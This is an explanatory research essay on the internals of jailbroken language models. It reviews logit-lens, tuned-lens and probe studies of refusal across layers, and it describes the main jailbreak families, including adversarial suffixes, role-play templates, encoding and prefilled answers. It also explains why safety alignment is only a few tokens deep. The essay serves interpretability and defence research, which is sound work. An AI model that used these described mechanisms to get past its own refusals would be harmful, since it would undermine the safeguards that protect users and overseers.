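# Do jailbreaks change only a language model's final response, or its internal computation at every layer?

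## What would it mean for a jailbreak to change only the final response?

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained language model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse, such as one for help with a burglary. People keep finding new jailbreaks despite developers' safety training. Much of the research on them compares prompts with answers without examining what happens inside the model. Other research examines the numbers that the model computes between the prompt and the answer.

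In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing* (2024), Zhao, Li and colleagues proposed LED, a defence that retrains a few chosen layers of a model. They noticed that some layers of a jailbroken model still favour words of refusal, even though the model goes on to comply. They suggested that jailbreaks might work by "altering the final response rather than the intermediate outputs of all layers". If that is right, a defender might be able to recover a refusal that the model has partly computed. The meaning of this suggestion depends on how a transformer (the architecture behind most current language models) computes its first word from a prompt.

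### From prompt to first word

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, so a 300-token answer takes 300 runs.

In each round the model looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for every token. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, about 32 of them in a typical model with 7 billion parameters. Each layer has two parts: attention, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward network, which transforms the information at a single position. Neither part overwrites the vector. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) set out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, each adds its output to a running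 sum, the residual stream. The value of that sum after a given layer is the hidden state:

hidden state after layer *l* = hidden state after layer *l* − 1 + attention output + feed-forward output

The state after the last layer is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added to it. The model multiplies this state by an output matrix to get a score, or logit, for each word in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Because matrix multiplication distributes over sums, each word's score also splits into one term per component. Ferrando and colleagues show how to use this to credit a layer with its share of a word's score, or with its share of the gap between two words' scores. (A rescaling step just before the output matrix, normalisation, makes the bookkeeping less tidy.)

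Attention at each token can draw only on that token and earlier ones, a restriction called causal masking. The tenth token, for example, can draw on tokens one to ten. Only the last position can draw on the whole prompt, and the model predicts the first word of its answer from the final hidden state there.

In a chat model, the chat template supplies the token at that last position. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, describe the usual template: a marker that opens the user's turn, the user's text, a marker that closes the turn, and a marker that opens the assistant's. The tokens after the user's text are called post-instruction tokens and are the same for every request. Refusal depends partly on them. When Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, left them out, the share of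 harmful requests that Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused fell from 96% to 58.9%. For Llama-2-7B-Chat it fell from 100% to 85.3%, and for Qwen2-7B-Instruct from 98% to 81.3%. Some of the drop may occur because a prompt without its closing markers is not in the format the developers trained the models on.

### Refusals and the ways around them

After pre-training, a language model just continues text. Developers then train it to refuse harmful requests, first with supervised fine-tuning on example answers and then usually with a method that rewards preferred answers over worse ones, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. The resulting refusals usually begin with the same few words. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave two chat models 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize"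 in 96.1% of cases, and a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model opened with "I am unable" in 96.7%. Researchers can therefore use the score of a typical opening word (a refusal token, such as "Sorry") as a rough stand-in for the whole refusal.

Jailbreaks come in many forms. The main families are these:

- **Adversarial suffix:** an automated search finds a string, often gibberish, that makes an agreeable opening more likely when it follows the request.
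- **Role-play template:** the attacker drops the request into a ready-made scenario or set of instructions.
- **Persuasion:** the attacker rewords the request and supplies reasons to help.
- **Encoded text:** the attacker writes the request in a cipher or some other unusual form.
- **Prefilled answer:** the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply and lets the model carry on from there.

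Calling a prefilled answer a "prompt" stretches the word, because the attacker puts text where the model's reply would go.

### Reading a middle layer as words

LED's observation comes from a technique known as the logit lens. All hidden states in a model have the same length, so nothing prevents a researcher from applying the output matrix to a state from the middle of the stack. For a chat prompt the procedure runs as follows:

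1. Run the model on the prompt and save the hidden state at the last prompt position after some layer, say layer 20.
2. Apply the model's final normalisation to it. *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) gives the reason: training has fitted the output matrix to normalised vectors.
3. Multiply by the output matrix, which yields one score for each vocabulary word.
4. Turn the scores into probabilities, and note the top word or the probability of a chosen one, such as "Sorry".
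5. Repeat for the other layers.

The result is the prediction the model would make at that layer if nothing more were added to the residual stream (*What do your logits know?*, 2026). The decoded words often make sense because the model builds its prediction gradually. In GPT-2, the decoded probabilities converge fairly steadily on the final answer from layer to layer (*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, 2023). But training never directly fits the middle layers' states to the output matrix, so *The Latin Substrate* (2026) treats the lens as a sign of what can be decoded, not as direct causal evidence.

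### Why the literal claim fails

In the LED sentence, "rather than the intermediate outputs of all layers" could mean that a jailbreak changes none of the intermediate outputs, which cannot be true, or that it changes only some of them.

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request in a plain prompt but answers it in a jailbroken one. Both prompts end in the same post-instruction tokens, so the last prompt position starts from the same vector in both runs. Yet the probabilities for the first word of the response differ. Because the weights are the same in both runs, those probabilities depend only on the final hidden state at that position, so that state must differ too. The final state is the starting vector plus what the layers add, so at least one layer must have added something different.

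In practice, the difference starts much earlier than this minimum. Attention in the first layer already uses the words the attacker changed, and every later layer works on the result. A prompt can change the answer only through these layers.

However, this argument shows little about jailbreaks in particular, because any change to the prompt, even swapping one harmless synonym for another, changes the intermediate states at the last prompt position in essentially every layer. It is more useful to find where the *safety-relevant* content changes, meaning the point at which the run stops carrying the information that the request is harmful, if it ever does, and the point at which it stops heading for a refusal. The weaker version of the LED suggestion, that some layers still decode to refusal, is a claim of this kind and needs evidence.

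One attack is an exception to this argument, although it falls outside the definition of a jailbreak as a prompt. Qi and colleagues also discuss sampling many answers to the same harmful request, under varied sampling settings, until one complies. The prompt and the weights stay the same, so every hidden state in the prompt is identical in refused and successful attempts. The attempts differ only in which words are sampled, so this attack does change only the response, at least until the first differing word goes back into the model as input.

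### Four invented layers

Even the weaker version needs care, because a decoded word is a coarse summary of a layer. Suppose a toy model has four layers, no normalisation, and only two candidates for the first word of its answer, one refusing and one complying. The starting vector favours neither word. Each layer adds some amount to the margin, which is the refusal score minus the compliance score. The logit lens gives the refusing word while the margin is positive.

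| Layer | Refused prompt adds | Running margin | Jailbroken prompt adds | Running margin | Decoded word under the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 1 | +1 | 1 | refusal |
| 2 | +2 | 3 | +1 | 2 | refusal |
| 3 | +2 | 5 | −1 | 1 | refusal |
| 4 | +1 | 6 | −3 | −2 | compliance |

The two runs diverge at layer 2, which pushes the jailbroken prompt towards refusal half as much as the refused prompt. Layer 3 pushes the jailbroken prompt away from refusal, lowering its margin to 1, compared with 5 for the refused prompt. Of the final gap of 8 between the margins, layer 2 accounts for 1, layer 3 for 3 and layer 4 for 4. Someone who looked only at the decoded words would conclude that the attack had no effect until layer 4.

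A different jailbreak could have layers that add +1, +2, +2 and −7, giving a running margin of 1, 3, 5 and −2. This attack leaves the first three layers' contributions unchanged and reverses the result in the last layer. Its decoded words and final margin are the same as in the table. The size of the margin at each layer distinguishes the two cases, but a list of top words does not.

The margins record what each layer added but not why. Suppose a researcher replaces layer 2's contribution in the jailbroken run with the one from the refused run and holds the rest fixed. The final margin becomes −1 and the model still complies, which makes layer 2 look unimportant. The same swap at layer 3 gives +1, a refusal. In a real model, though, the later layers take layer 2's output as their input, and their contributions of −1 and −3 may only be responses to a weak signal from earlier layers. Restoring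 layer 2 could then restore everything after it. Researchers test this with activation patching, in which they copy a state from one run into the other and let the remaining layers recompute. This can settle questions about cause that decoding leaves open.

### Depth, token position and time

"Only the final response" also runs together three different contrasts, and the literature moves between them without much warning.

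One question is depth, meaning whether an attack changes only the late layers or all of them. In an appendix to the LED paper, Zhao and colleagues edited 50 successful jailbreaks step by step into prompts that the model refused, and compared hidden states across layers. The pairs stayed fairly similar through the middle layers and separated only in the late ones, so they concluded that jailbreaks mainly interfere with later layers. In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) propose that early layers register that a request is malicious, middle layers turn this into words with a negative tone, and late layers refine those words into a refusal. On their account, a jailbreak disturbs the link between the early and middle stages. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, found that attacks suppress certain attention heads (the parallel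 units that make up a layer's attention) concentrated in the early layers, while a group of safety-related heads in the middle layers stays active.

The three accounts place the change in late, middle and early layers, but they may still be compatible because they rest on different measurements. LED's appendix compares whole vectors, Zhou and colleagues rely largely on decoded words, and Yin and colleagues track single attention heads. A small early change that grows through later layers, as in the invented example, could produce all three results in the same model, though whether it does would have to be tested.

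A jailbreak can also change the internal state at one token but not at another a few tokens earlier in the same layer. Researchers usually apply the logit lens to refusals only at the last prompt position, although a request occupies many others. Zhao and colleagues compared the last token of the user's text with the last post-instruction token, which is the last prompt position. At the end of the user's text, the internal states for harmful requests that the model wrongly accepted resembled those for harmful requests it refused. At the last prompt position, they resembled those for harmless requests it accepted.

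Because of causal masking, a token's hidden states depend only on that token and the ones before it. A suffix added after the request therefore cannot change the hidden states of the request's own tokens at any layer, whether or not the attack works. If a researcher finds the same trace of harmfulness at those tokens with and without the suffix, the result provides no information about the attack. A role-play template that places its text before the request, however, can change the hidden states at every token that follows.

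The remaining distinction is whether the attack changes the first words of the answer or the model's behaviour throughout it. Qi and colleagues compared chat models with their counterparts without safety training on harmful answers. The two gave clearly different probabilities for the first few tokens and much more similar ones after that. They trace this to the training data. People who write example refusals don't start with half of a harmful answer, and a model that always opens with a refusal is almost never penalised for what it would have done after a different opening. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats the pattern as an established fact about current models. It also reports that a model trained to write out an assessment before its decision differs from its counterpart without that training mostly during the assessment, so the pattern seems to come from how developers train models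 rather than from the architecture.

Prefilling the answer is the clearest case of a jailbreak that changes the response without changing how the model processes the prompt. The attacker writes the start of the model's answer, which comes after the prompt, so causal masking keeps it from affecting the hidden states at any prompt token, in any layer. Those states are exactly the same as when the model refuses. Yet when Qi and colleagues supplied more tokens of a harmful answer, the rate at which their chat models continued it rose from near zero to over 50%.

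## What do the layers of a jailbroken model decode to?

The LED paper's claim that some layers still favour refusal is based on decoding two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. Zhao and colleagues took jailbreak prompts that had already produced a harmful answer and applied the logit lens to every layer. The prompts came from published attacks, including GCG, which searches for an adversarial suffix, and AutoDAN, which searches for a template that reads like ordinary text.

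Llama-2-7B is a cleaner test than Mistral-7B. When Zhao and colleagues gave both models plain harmful requests with no defence in place, Llama-2-7B refused all of them, so a successful attack on it overturned a refusal. Mistral-7B answered 64.8% of them, so some of its "jailbroken" prompts may have contained requests it would have answered without an attack.

### The toxic score

To summarise what a layer decodes to, Zhao and colleagues first note the word with which the model actually opens its harmful answer, typically "Sure". They call this the toxic token. They then compare its value at a given layer with the highest value that any word has there:

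T = v(toxic token) / max(v)

Here v is the list of decoded values, one for each token in the vocabulary. A layer scores 1 if the toxic token has the highest value and close to 0 if its value is very low. Zhao and colleagues average the score over many prompts and treat a layer as toxic if the average is above 0.5.

In the paper's worked example, a layer gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.6 and "Sure" 0.4. The toxic score is 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, so the layer counts as toxic even though its top word is a refusal. With only two candidate words, "Sure" needs just over a third of the probability to cross the threshold. "Toxic" therefore means that the layer gives compliance a substantial share of the probability, though not necessarily the largest.

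If the model always picks the most likely token, the toxic token is by definition the top token at the last layer. The last layer then scores 1 for every successful jailbreak, whatever the attack did, so only the scores of earlier layers are informative.

It also matters what kind of number v contains, and Zhao and colleagues use the words "logits" and "probability" for the same values. The two readings differ enormously. Softmax turns a difference between two logits into a ratio between two probabilities:

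probability of word A / probability of word B = e^(logit of A − logit of B)

The values in the worked example add up to one, which suggests that v holds probabilities. A score of 0.5 would then mean that the toxic token is half as likely as the top word, a gap of about 0.69 between their logits. If v held raw logits instead, a toxic token at 10 and a top word at 20 would also score 0.5, but the top word would be about 22,000 times as likely.

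On that reading, the jailbroken prompt in the invented four-layer model has toxic scores of 0.37, 0.14, 0.37 and 1, because its margins in favour of refusal were 1, 2, 1 and −2. Only the last layer counts as toxic, so the score doesn't show the changes at layers 2 and 3, and neither did the decoded words.

### Refusal and compliance in the same layers

Zhao and colleagues draw two conclusions that are hard to reconcile. Some layers keep a relatively high probability of refusal tokens, but several late layers, not just the last, tend to give the toxic token a high probability. In both models, they chose layers 29, 30 and 31 as the ones whose decoded output their defence should correct. Layers 29 and 30 would need no correction if the attack had altered only the final response.

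The two conclusions are compatible if refusal and compliance are both strong candidates in the same layers, as in the "Sorry" and "Sure" example. But showing that both are strong candidates in a layer is a weaker finding than showing that the attack did not affect that layer.

Judging how contested they are requires refusal values for each layer, which the text of the published paper doesn't give. The paper does include a plot for layers 26 to 31, but the plot doesn't match its caption. The caption describes toxic scores for both models over 100 adversarial prompts, but the vertical axis is labeled "Safety Score", and the two curves are for plain harmful and adversarial prompts on Llama-2-7B alone.

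In the first preprint, from May 2024, Zhao and colleagues calculate a refusal score by dividing the value of the refusal token by the highest value at the same layer. They again use 100 adversarial prompts on the 7-billion-parameter Llama. For these prompts, the score is between 0.4 and 0.6 at layers 26 to 30 and falls below 0.2 at the last layer. For plain harmful prompts, it is 1.

These numbers are the most direct evidence for the LED suggestion, and they support part of it. Refusal words are still among the candidates in late layers on prompts that the model goes on to answer. But the attack had an effect well before the end. At layer 26, the earliest in the plot, a refusal word scores highest for a plain harmful prompt, while the refusal score for a jailbroken prompt is about half as high. So the difference arose in layer 26 or earlier. The plot omits the first 26 of the model's 32 layers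 (numbered from 0).

Zhao and colleagues take the drop at the end as a sign that attacks act on the later layers, especially the final one. The score can't establish this, because it is 1 whenever a refusal word leads, however large the lead. Suppose that at layer 26 refusal leads by 5 logits on a plain harmful prompt but trails by 0.7 with the jailbreak. The score drops from 1 to 0.5. If refusal then trails by 1.6 at the last layer, the score drops from 0.5 to 0.2. The two drops look roughly comparable on the plot, but the logit gap changes by 5.7 in the first and by 0.9 in the second.

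The same average refusal score can also result from different shares of jailbroken prompts decoding to refusal. An average of 0.5 could mean that a refusal word is half as likely as the top word for every prompt, so none decodes to refusal. It could also mean that a refusal word is the top word for half the prompts and very unlikely for the other half. The average does set an upper limit on the share, because a prompt with a refusal word on top scores 1 and no prompt scores below 0. At layers 26 to 30, at most about 40% to 60% of the jailbroken prompts can have had a refusal word as their top word, and the true share could be as low as zero.

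The published paper gives two different rules for selecting layers. The main text selects layers whose toxic score is above 0.5, while the pseudocode in the appendix selects layers whose refusal score is below 0.5. The rules can select different layers, as the following table shows. Its first row is the paper's own example, and the others are invented.

| Decoded values at the layer | Toxic score | Selected by toxic score? | Refusal score | Selected by refusal score? |
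|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" 0.6, "Sure" 0.4 | 0.67 | yes | 1 | no |
| "Sure" 0.5, "Sorry" 0.3 | 1 | yes | 0.6 | no |
| "Sure" 0.6, "Sorry" 0.2 | 1 | yes | 0.33 | yes |
| "the" 0.05, "Sure" 0.02, "Sorry" 0.01 | 0.4 | no | 0.2 | yes |

In the last row, the layer favours neither answer. Early layers often look like this, so applying the refusal rule literally would select many of them. Zhao and colleagues selected layers 29 to 31, so they presumably applied one of the rules only to late layers. More generally, a low refusal score doesn't show that a jailbreak has made a layer favour compliance.

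### Fifty minimal edits

LED's appendix has a better-designed comparison, between 50 jailbreaks and refused versions of the same prompts. Zhao and colleagues made the jailbreaks with GCG and AutoDAN, then edited only the adversarial part of each to bring the refusal back. They also made a harmless version of each jailbreak by replacing words in the request itself. In their printed example, "bomb" becomes "book". Each jailbreak therefore differs by very little text from both its refused version and its harmless version.

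They then measured the cosine similarity between the hidden states of each pair, layer by layer. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In layers 0 to 10, all three kinds of prompt had very similar hidden states. From layer 11 on, the harmless prompts diverged from both the jailbroken and the refused ones, which separated from each other only in the late layers.

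This is some evidence that a jailbroken prompt still resembles harmful prompts in the middle layers. Shared text alone doesn't explain this, because refused and harmless prompts diverge in the early layers even though the pair in the printed example differs by only one word of the request. The content of the request evidently matters more in the middle layers than the exact wording of the suffix.

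However, the kind of content is still unclear. Replacing a bomb with a book makes the request harmless, but it also changes the subject. The jailbroken and refused versions are both about bombs, so they could stay close in the middle layers only because they share a topic. A comparison with harmless questions about bombs would help separate the effect of harmfulness from that of topic.

The similarities are also all high. The plot's vertical axis runs only from 0.75 to 1, so even the pairs whose similarity Zhao and colleagues call "quite small" point in much the same direction. Two vectors can be very similar overall and still differ in a way that decides the answer. Suppose a state has two components, one that all prompts share and one that favours refusal if positive and compliance if negative. The states (10, 1) and (10, −1) lead to opposite answers, but their cosine similarity is 99/101,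 or about 0.98. A jailbreak could therefore switch off the refusal in the middle layers and leave the similarity curve almost flat.

### Words in the middle layers

Zhou and colleagues decoded hidden states from different layers, taken at the last prompt position. They used harmful questions from three public benchmarks and harmless questions written by GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the first few layers decode to nothing intelligible. Around layers 16 to 24, words such as "sorry" and "unsafe" appear for harmful questions, and words such as "glad" and "good" for harmless ones.

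In the base models, which have had no safety training, these layers tend to decode to a formatting word such as "answer" whether the question is harmful or not. Zhou and colleagues conclude that safety training creates the link between a harmful request and negative words in these layers.

Zhou and colleagues describe the slant as positive or negative "emotion". They explain in an appendix that a positive word leads towards answering and a negative word leads towards refusing, so the term doesn't refer to feelings. They sorted the words by hand. The positive list includes "Sure", "certainly" and "step", and the negative list includes "cannot", "sorry", "illegal" and "fake". A third list holds words that could begin either kind of response, such as "I", "As" and "Here".

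Some of these choices affect what counts as a refusal. If someone asks how to make a fake passport, a layer may decode to "fake" because of the subject, not because the model is heading towards a refusal. The opposite problem arises with "I", which Zhou and colleagues class as neutral even though it begins nearly all of Llama-2-7B's refusals. The LED paper uses openings such as "I cannot" and "As a" as examples of a safe response. A layer that decodes to "I" could therefore count as a refusal under the LED paper's scheme but as undecided under Zhou and colleagues'.

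For jailbreaks, Zhou and colleagues used GCG, AutoDAN and DeepInception, which embeds the request in a fictional scenario. The effect differed by model:

- **Vicuna-7B v1.5:** the negative words give way to positive ones such as "Sure" and "Step".
- **Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1:** the middle layers become ambiguous, with a mixture of positive, neutral and negative words.
- **Llama-2 and Llama-3 chat models:** the negative words mostly hold.

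Based on these results, they argue that a jailbreak breaks the link between the early layers, where their classifiers could still detect a harmful request, and the middle layers. A separate grafting experiment, which overwrites one middle-layer state, is meant to show that this break affects the answer.

The Mistral result is the hardest to interpret. The decoded words come from both successful and failed jailbreak prompts, and the attacks succeeded on this model about 73% of the time. The result could be ambiguous because a typical jailbroken prompt produces ambiguous signals in the middle layers, or because the collection combines clear successes with clear failures. This version of Mistral also answered 39% of harmful requests without a jailbreak, so some of the ambiguity may have been present before any attack.

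Zhou and colleagues found that when a weak attack fails on a model with stronger safety training, it slightly disturbs the middle layers, but refusal words regain the lead in later layers. A disturbance in the middle layers therefore need not determine the answer. They also state that a model produces harmful content only when positive words completely dominate the middle layers, but they allow in the next sentence that ambiguous middle layers may be enough. The Mistral result fits this weaker claim better.

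### Does agreement between prompts predict safety?

Zhou and colleagues also reduce the middle-layer decoding to one number per model, which they call top-5 intermediate consistency. For one layer, the calculation is:

1. Decode the layer for each harmful prompt and keep the five highest-scoring words.
2. For every word, work out the share of prompts that have it among their five.
3. Take the five words with the largest shares and average those shares.

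If the five most common words appear for 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% of the prompts, the consistency is 0.70. A value of 1 means that all prompts decode to the same five words. Zhou and colleagues average the consistency over eight layers (16 to 23 in 32-layer models and 21 to 28 in 40-layer models).

Here are their results for seven chat models, with attack success rates rounded to the nearest percentage point. The figures follow the published version because the preprint lists the first three values for Mistral-7B v0.2 in the wrong order.

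| Model | Plain harmful requests answered | Jailbreak success | Mean consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0% | 5% | 0.66 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0% | 1% | 0.81 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0% | 1% | 0.54 |
| Vicuna-7B v1.5 | 11% | 65% | 0.25 |
| Vicuna-13B v1.5 | 5% | 48% | 0.36 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 | 39% | 73% | 0.41 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 | 7% | 68% | 0.48 |

Zhou and colleagues report that consistency has a correlation of −0.516 with the success rate of plain harmful requests and −0.810 with that of jailbreaks. In other words, models whose middle layers decode to the same few words for all harmful prompts tend to be harder to jailbreak. (The figures in their published table give slightly weaker correlations, of about −0.46 and −0.80.)

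The stronger correlation is suggestive, but it comes from only seven models. With so few, a correlation must be larger than about 0.75 in size to be significant at the usual 5% level, so only the jailbreak correlation qualifies. Even that one mostly reflects a gap between two groups. Jailbreaks succeeded at most 5% of the time on the three Llama chat models and at least 48% of the time on the other four. Among those four, the correlation is weak and has the opposite sign, at about +0.24. Consistency may reflect how Meta trained its chat models as much as any general law about middle layers.

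Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B come from the same pre-trained model, yet their consistencies in the table are 0.66 and 0.25. This difference supports the view that later training, rather than pre-training, produces the shared words.

However, Zhou and colleagues calculated the measure only on plain harmful prompts, without jailbreaks, so it doesn't measure what the layers decode to during an attack. The correlation links how a model processes these plain prompts to how often attacks on the same model succeed. The formula also doesn't distinguish refusal from compliance, since a model that decoded to "Sure" and four related words for every harmful prompt would get a perfect score.

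### Where the two studies meet

The two papers place the main effect of a jailbreak at different depths, but their decoding results barely overlap. LED's refusal scores cover layers 26 to 31 of Llama-2-7B under successful attacks. The jailbreak figures in Zhou and colleagues' paper start at layer 16 and mostly stop at layer 24, and they show clear disruption in Vicuna and Mistral. Zhou and colleagues also tested Llama-2-7B, but fewer than one in twenty of their attacks on it succeeded. So neither paper shows what the middle layers of Llama-2-7B decode to when a jailbreak succeeds, which is the evidence needed to distinguish the two accounts.

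The results that can be compared all show the change before the last layer. Vicuna already favours "Sure" and "Step" by its middle layers, and refusal no longer has a secure lead in Llama-2-7B by layer 26.

The similarity test doesn't necessarily conflict with Zhou and colleagues' results, even though jailbroken and refused prompts stay close in the same layers where the decoded words change. A few decoded words can change while most of the vector stays the same, as the example with a cosine of 0.98 shows. The same reasoning applies to the early layers, where LED's prompts all look alike but a classifier can separate harmful from harmless ones. A classifier needs only one small, reliable difference, which can easily be hidden in a similarity score that mostly reflects what the prompts share.

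The papers still disagree about what a successful attack looks like. Zhou and colleagues' stronger claim is that positive words must take over completely before a model complies. LED's refusal scores of around a half in layers 26 to 30 are hard to reconcile with this, unless refusal words disappear in the middle layers and then partly return. That is possible, since refusals do regain the lead in failed attacks. If refusal words appear at intermediate layers both when an attack fails and when it works, their presence is weak evidence of how close the model came to refusing.

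LED's 50 edited pairs would be well suited to settling this, because the two prompts in each pair are nearly identical but get opposite answers from the same model. Zhao and colleagues compared the whole hidden states for each pair. A further test could decode both prompts at every layer and report the margin between refusal and compliance instead of a capped ratio. That would show where the two runs diverge and whether refusal ever scores higher than compliance in the successful jailbreak.

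In a later paper, *Layer-Level Self-Exposure and Patch*, Ouyang, Gu and colleagues build a defence on the idea that certain layers tend to produce affirmative tokens when they process harmful prompts. This fits LED's finding that several late layers favour compliance, but the paper doesn't test the other half of LED's observation, that some layers keep favouring refusal while a jailbreak succeeds.

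The age of the models also limits the evidence. Llama-2, Vicuna, Mistral-7B and Llama-3 date from 2023 or 2024 and begin their answers immediately, so the first word after the prompt is a reasonable sign of whether they will refuse. Many newer models write out their reasoning first. At the last prompt position, they predict the first word of that reasoning, which may be the same whether they will refuse or answer. To repeat the LED or Zhou experiments on these models, researchers would have to decode the position where the reasoning ends and the answer begins. By then, the hidden state depends on the model's reasoning as well as the attacker's prompt.

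## How far can probes and decoded tokens be trusted?

Suppose a researcher uses the logit lens to decode layer 20 of a jailbroken model and finds "Sorry" as the top token. This doesn't establish that the attack hadn't yet worked at layer 20 or that a later layer reversed a refusal. The logit lens doesn't show whether the decoded word reflects where the computation was heading, or whether later layers used whatever produced it.

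### What the logit lens leaves out

In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose and colleagues point out that the logit lens assumes, somewhat arbitrarily, that later layers add nothing. Suppose the layers after layer 20 lower the margin of refusal over compliance by about 3 on almost every prompt, harmful or not. A margin of +2 at layer 20 then normally falls to about −1 and the model complies, but the lens shows a refusal at layer 20 because it leaves out the later layers.

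Belrose and colleagues measured the size of such distortions by comparing the average probability that the lens gives each word, over a large sample of text, with the average probability in the model's final output. Their measure was KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. In the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, the divergence was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of the 160-million-parameter and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models differ by only 0.0068 bits.

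A constant bias affects all prompts at a layer in the same way, so comparing prompts is more reliable than interpreting the result for a single prompt. Zhou and colleagues decoded "sorry" for harmful questions and "glad" for harmless ones. This contrast is better evidence than finding only that "sorry" is the top token at some layer.

Comparing prompts doesn't solve the problem of basis. A middle layer may represent a coming refusal along a direction that the output matrix doesn't use, so the lens won't show the refusal until later layers turn that direction into a high score for "Sorry". The lens can also give a false sign of refusal when a middle state happens to overlap with the direction for "Sorry" but later layers ignore or cancel the overlap. Belrose and colleagues found that the pattern of variation in hidden states drifts with depth and often changes sharply at the last layer. In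 BLOOM and OPT-125M, two of the models they tested, the top decoded token in more than half of the layers was often just the last input token.

Early layers are especially hard to decode. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that the logit lens's top tokens in these layers are mostly outside the 1,000 most frequent. Random picks would mostly be too, because the vocabulary has tens of thousands of less frequent tokens. A layer in the first third of the stack may hold the information that leads to a refusal word even if it doesn't decode to one.

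### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' remedy, the tuned lens, adds a learned correction for each layer before decoding:

tuned lens at layer *l* = logit lens applied to (*A* × hidden state + *b*)

The vector *b* replaces the assumption that later layers add nothing with an estimate of what they usually add. In the example above, it would add the missing −3 and change the margin from +2 to −1, so the lens would show compliance. The matrix *A* converts the middle state to the basis that the output matrix uses.

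To find *A* and *b*, Belrose and colleagues freeze the model, run it on ordinary text and adjust the correction until the decoded probabilities match the model's final probabilities as closely as possible. They train the lens to match the model's output rather than the correct next word, so that training doesn't reward the lens for learning things the model hasn't. The corrected predictions are less biased and closer to the final output. A lens fitted to LLaMA 13B also worked well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model derived from it, so a researcher may not need a new lens for every fine-tuned model.

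They also tested whether the lens depends on the same features as the model. They searched for the directions in the hidden state that most affect the lens's output, then erased each one from the model's hidden state by setting it to its average value. At layer 18 of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, directions with a larger effect on the lens's output also tended to have a larger effect on the model's, with a rank correlation of 0.89. On a 160-million-parameter Pythia, they also replaced the values along the ten most important directions with values from a different text. The resulting changes in the lens's output and the model's output matched more closely in later layers than in earlier ones.

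This is reassuring about the tuned lens in general, but the directions came from ordinary text and were not selected for their role in refusal. A tuned-lens reading of "Sorry" means roughly that similar states usually lead to "Sorry", and a successful jailbreak could be an exception. If the lens were trained on text that included many successful jailbreaks, it could make the opposite error, because its correction might learn to recognise the attack and decode to "Sure" before the model has computed that response.

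*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that the tuned lens's learned corrections may hide intermediate steps and make a middle layer's prediction look more like the final one. It cites evidence that the tuned lens skips intermediate computation more than the logit lens does. That would be a drawback in a test of LED, whose claim is about intermediate words that differ from the final answer. The review also notes that both lenses give only correlational evidence.

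The choice of lens doesn't always matter. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) replaced the logit lens with a tuned lens on 100 held-out prompts from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and found no significant effect on its results. Choosing between "yes" and "no" resembles choosing between refusing and complying, but the check used a single training run and no jailbreaks. LED and Zhou and colleagues used the plain logit lens, so their measurements would be worth repeating with both lenses.

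### What a probe may have learned

A probe does not use the output matrix. The researcher labels prompts from two groups, trains a small classifier on the hidden states of some and tests it on the rest. High accuracy shows that the hidden states differ between the groups, but the groups may differ in many ways. Jailbreaks tend to be longer than plain requests and full of unusual instructions, so a classifier can separate the two by length or wording without using anything related to safety.

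Zhou and colleagues trained two kinds of simple classifier to separate harmful questions from harmless ones at every layer, and accuracy passed 95% within the first few layers. They also trained the classifiers to sort prompts into jailbroken, plain harmful and harmless. After the first layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat, one of the classifiers, a small neural network, sorted 97% of prompts correctly. This early accuracy could reflect differences in vocabulary, since a single layer has little chance to combine words into a meaning.

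A shuffled-label control tested for overfitting, where a classifier memorises its training examples. 500 harmless prompts, half written by GPT-4 and half by Claude 3 Opus, were put in random order, and the first 250 were labelled as one class and the rest as the other. For most models, accuracy on held-out prompts was close to the 50% expected from guessing. For Mistral and Llama-3 in chat format, it averaged about 66% to 67%.

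Zhou and colleagues suggest that these higher figures may come from a difference in how the models compute attention. A simpler possibility is that the classes were uneven. Some of the figures, such as 0.702, are impossible with the 150 test prompts the experiment should have had but possible with 225, which would imply 750 prompts in total. If 500 were in one class and 250 in the other, always guessing the larger class would score about 67%.

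The shuffled-label control shows that classifiers this simple can't reach 95% on new prompts with arbitrary labels, so the original labels must follow some real pattern. But shuffling removes every pattern at once, including harmfulness, length, style and source, so the control can't show which one the classifier used.

In a second control in the same appendix, Zhou and colleagues labelled the harmless prompts by author, GPT-4 or Claude. The two groups covered very similar topics, yet the classifiers distinguished them with an average accuracy of about 94% to 97% across layers. GPT-4's prompts averaged 9.8 tokens and Claude's 13.9, but Zhou and colleagues couldn't establish whether length explained the accuracy. In their main experiment, the two models wrote only the harmless questions, so the harmful and harmless questions also differed in source. An accuracy above 95% therefore doesn't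 show that the classifiers detected harm.

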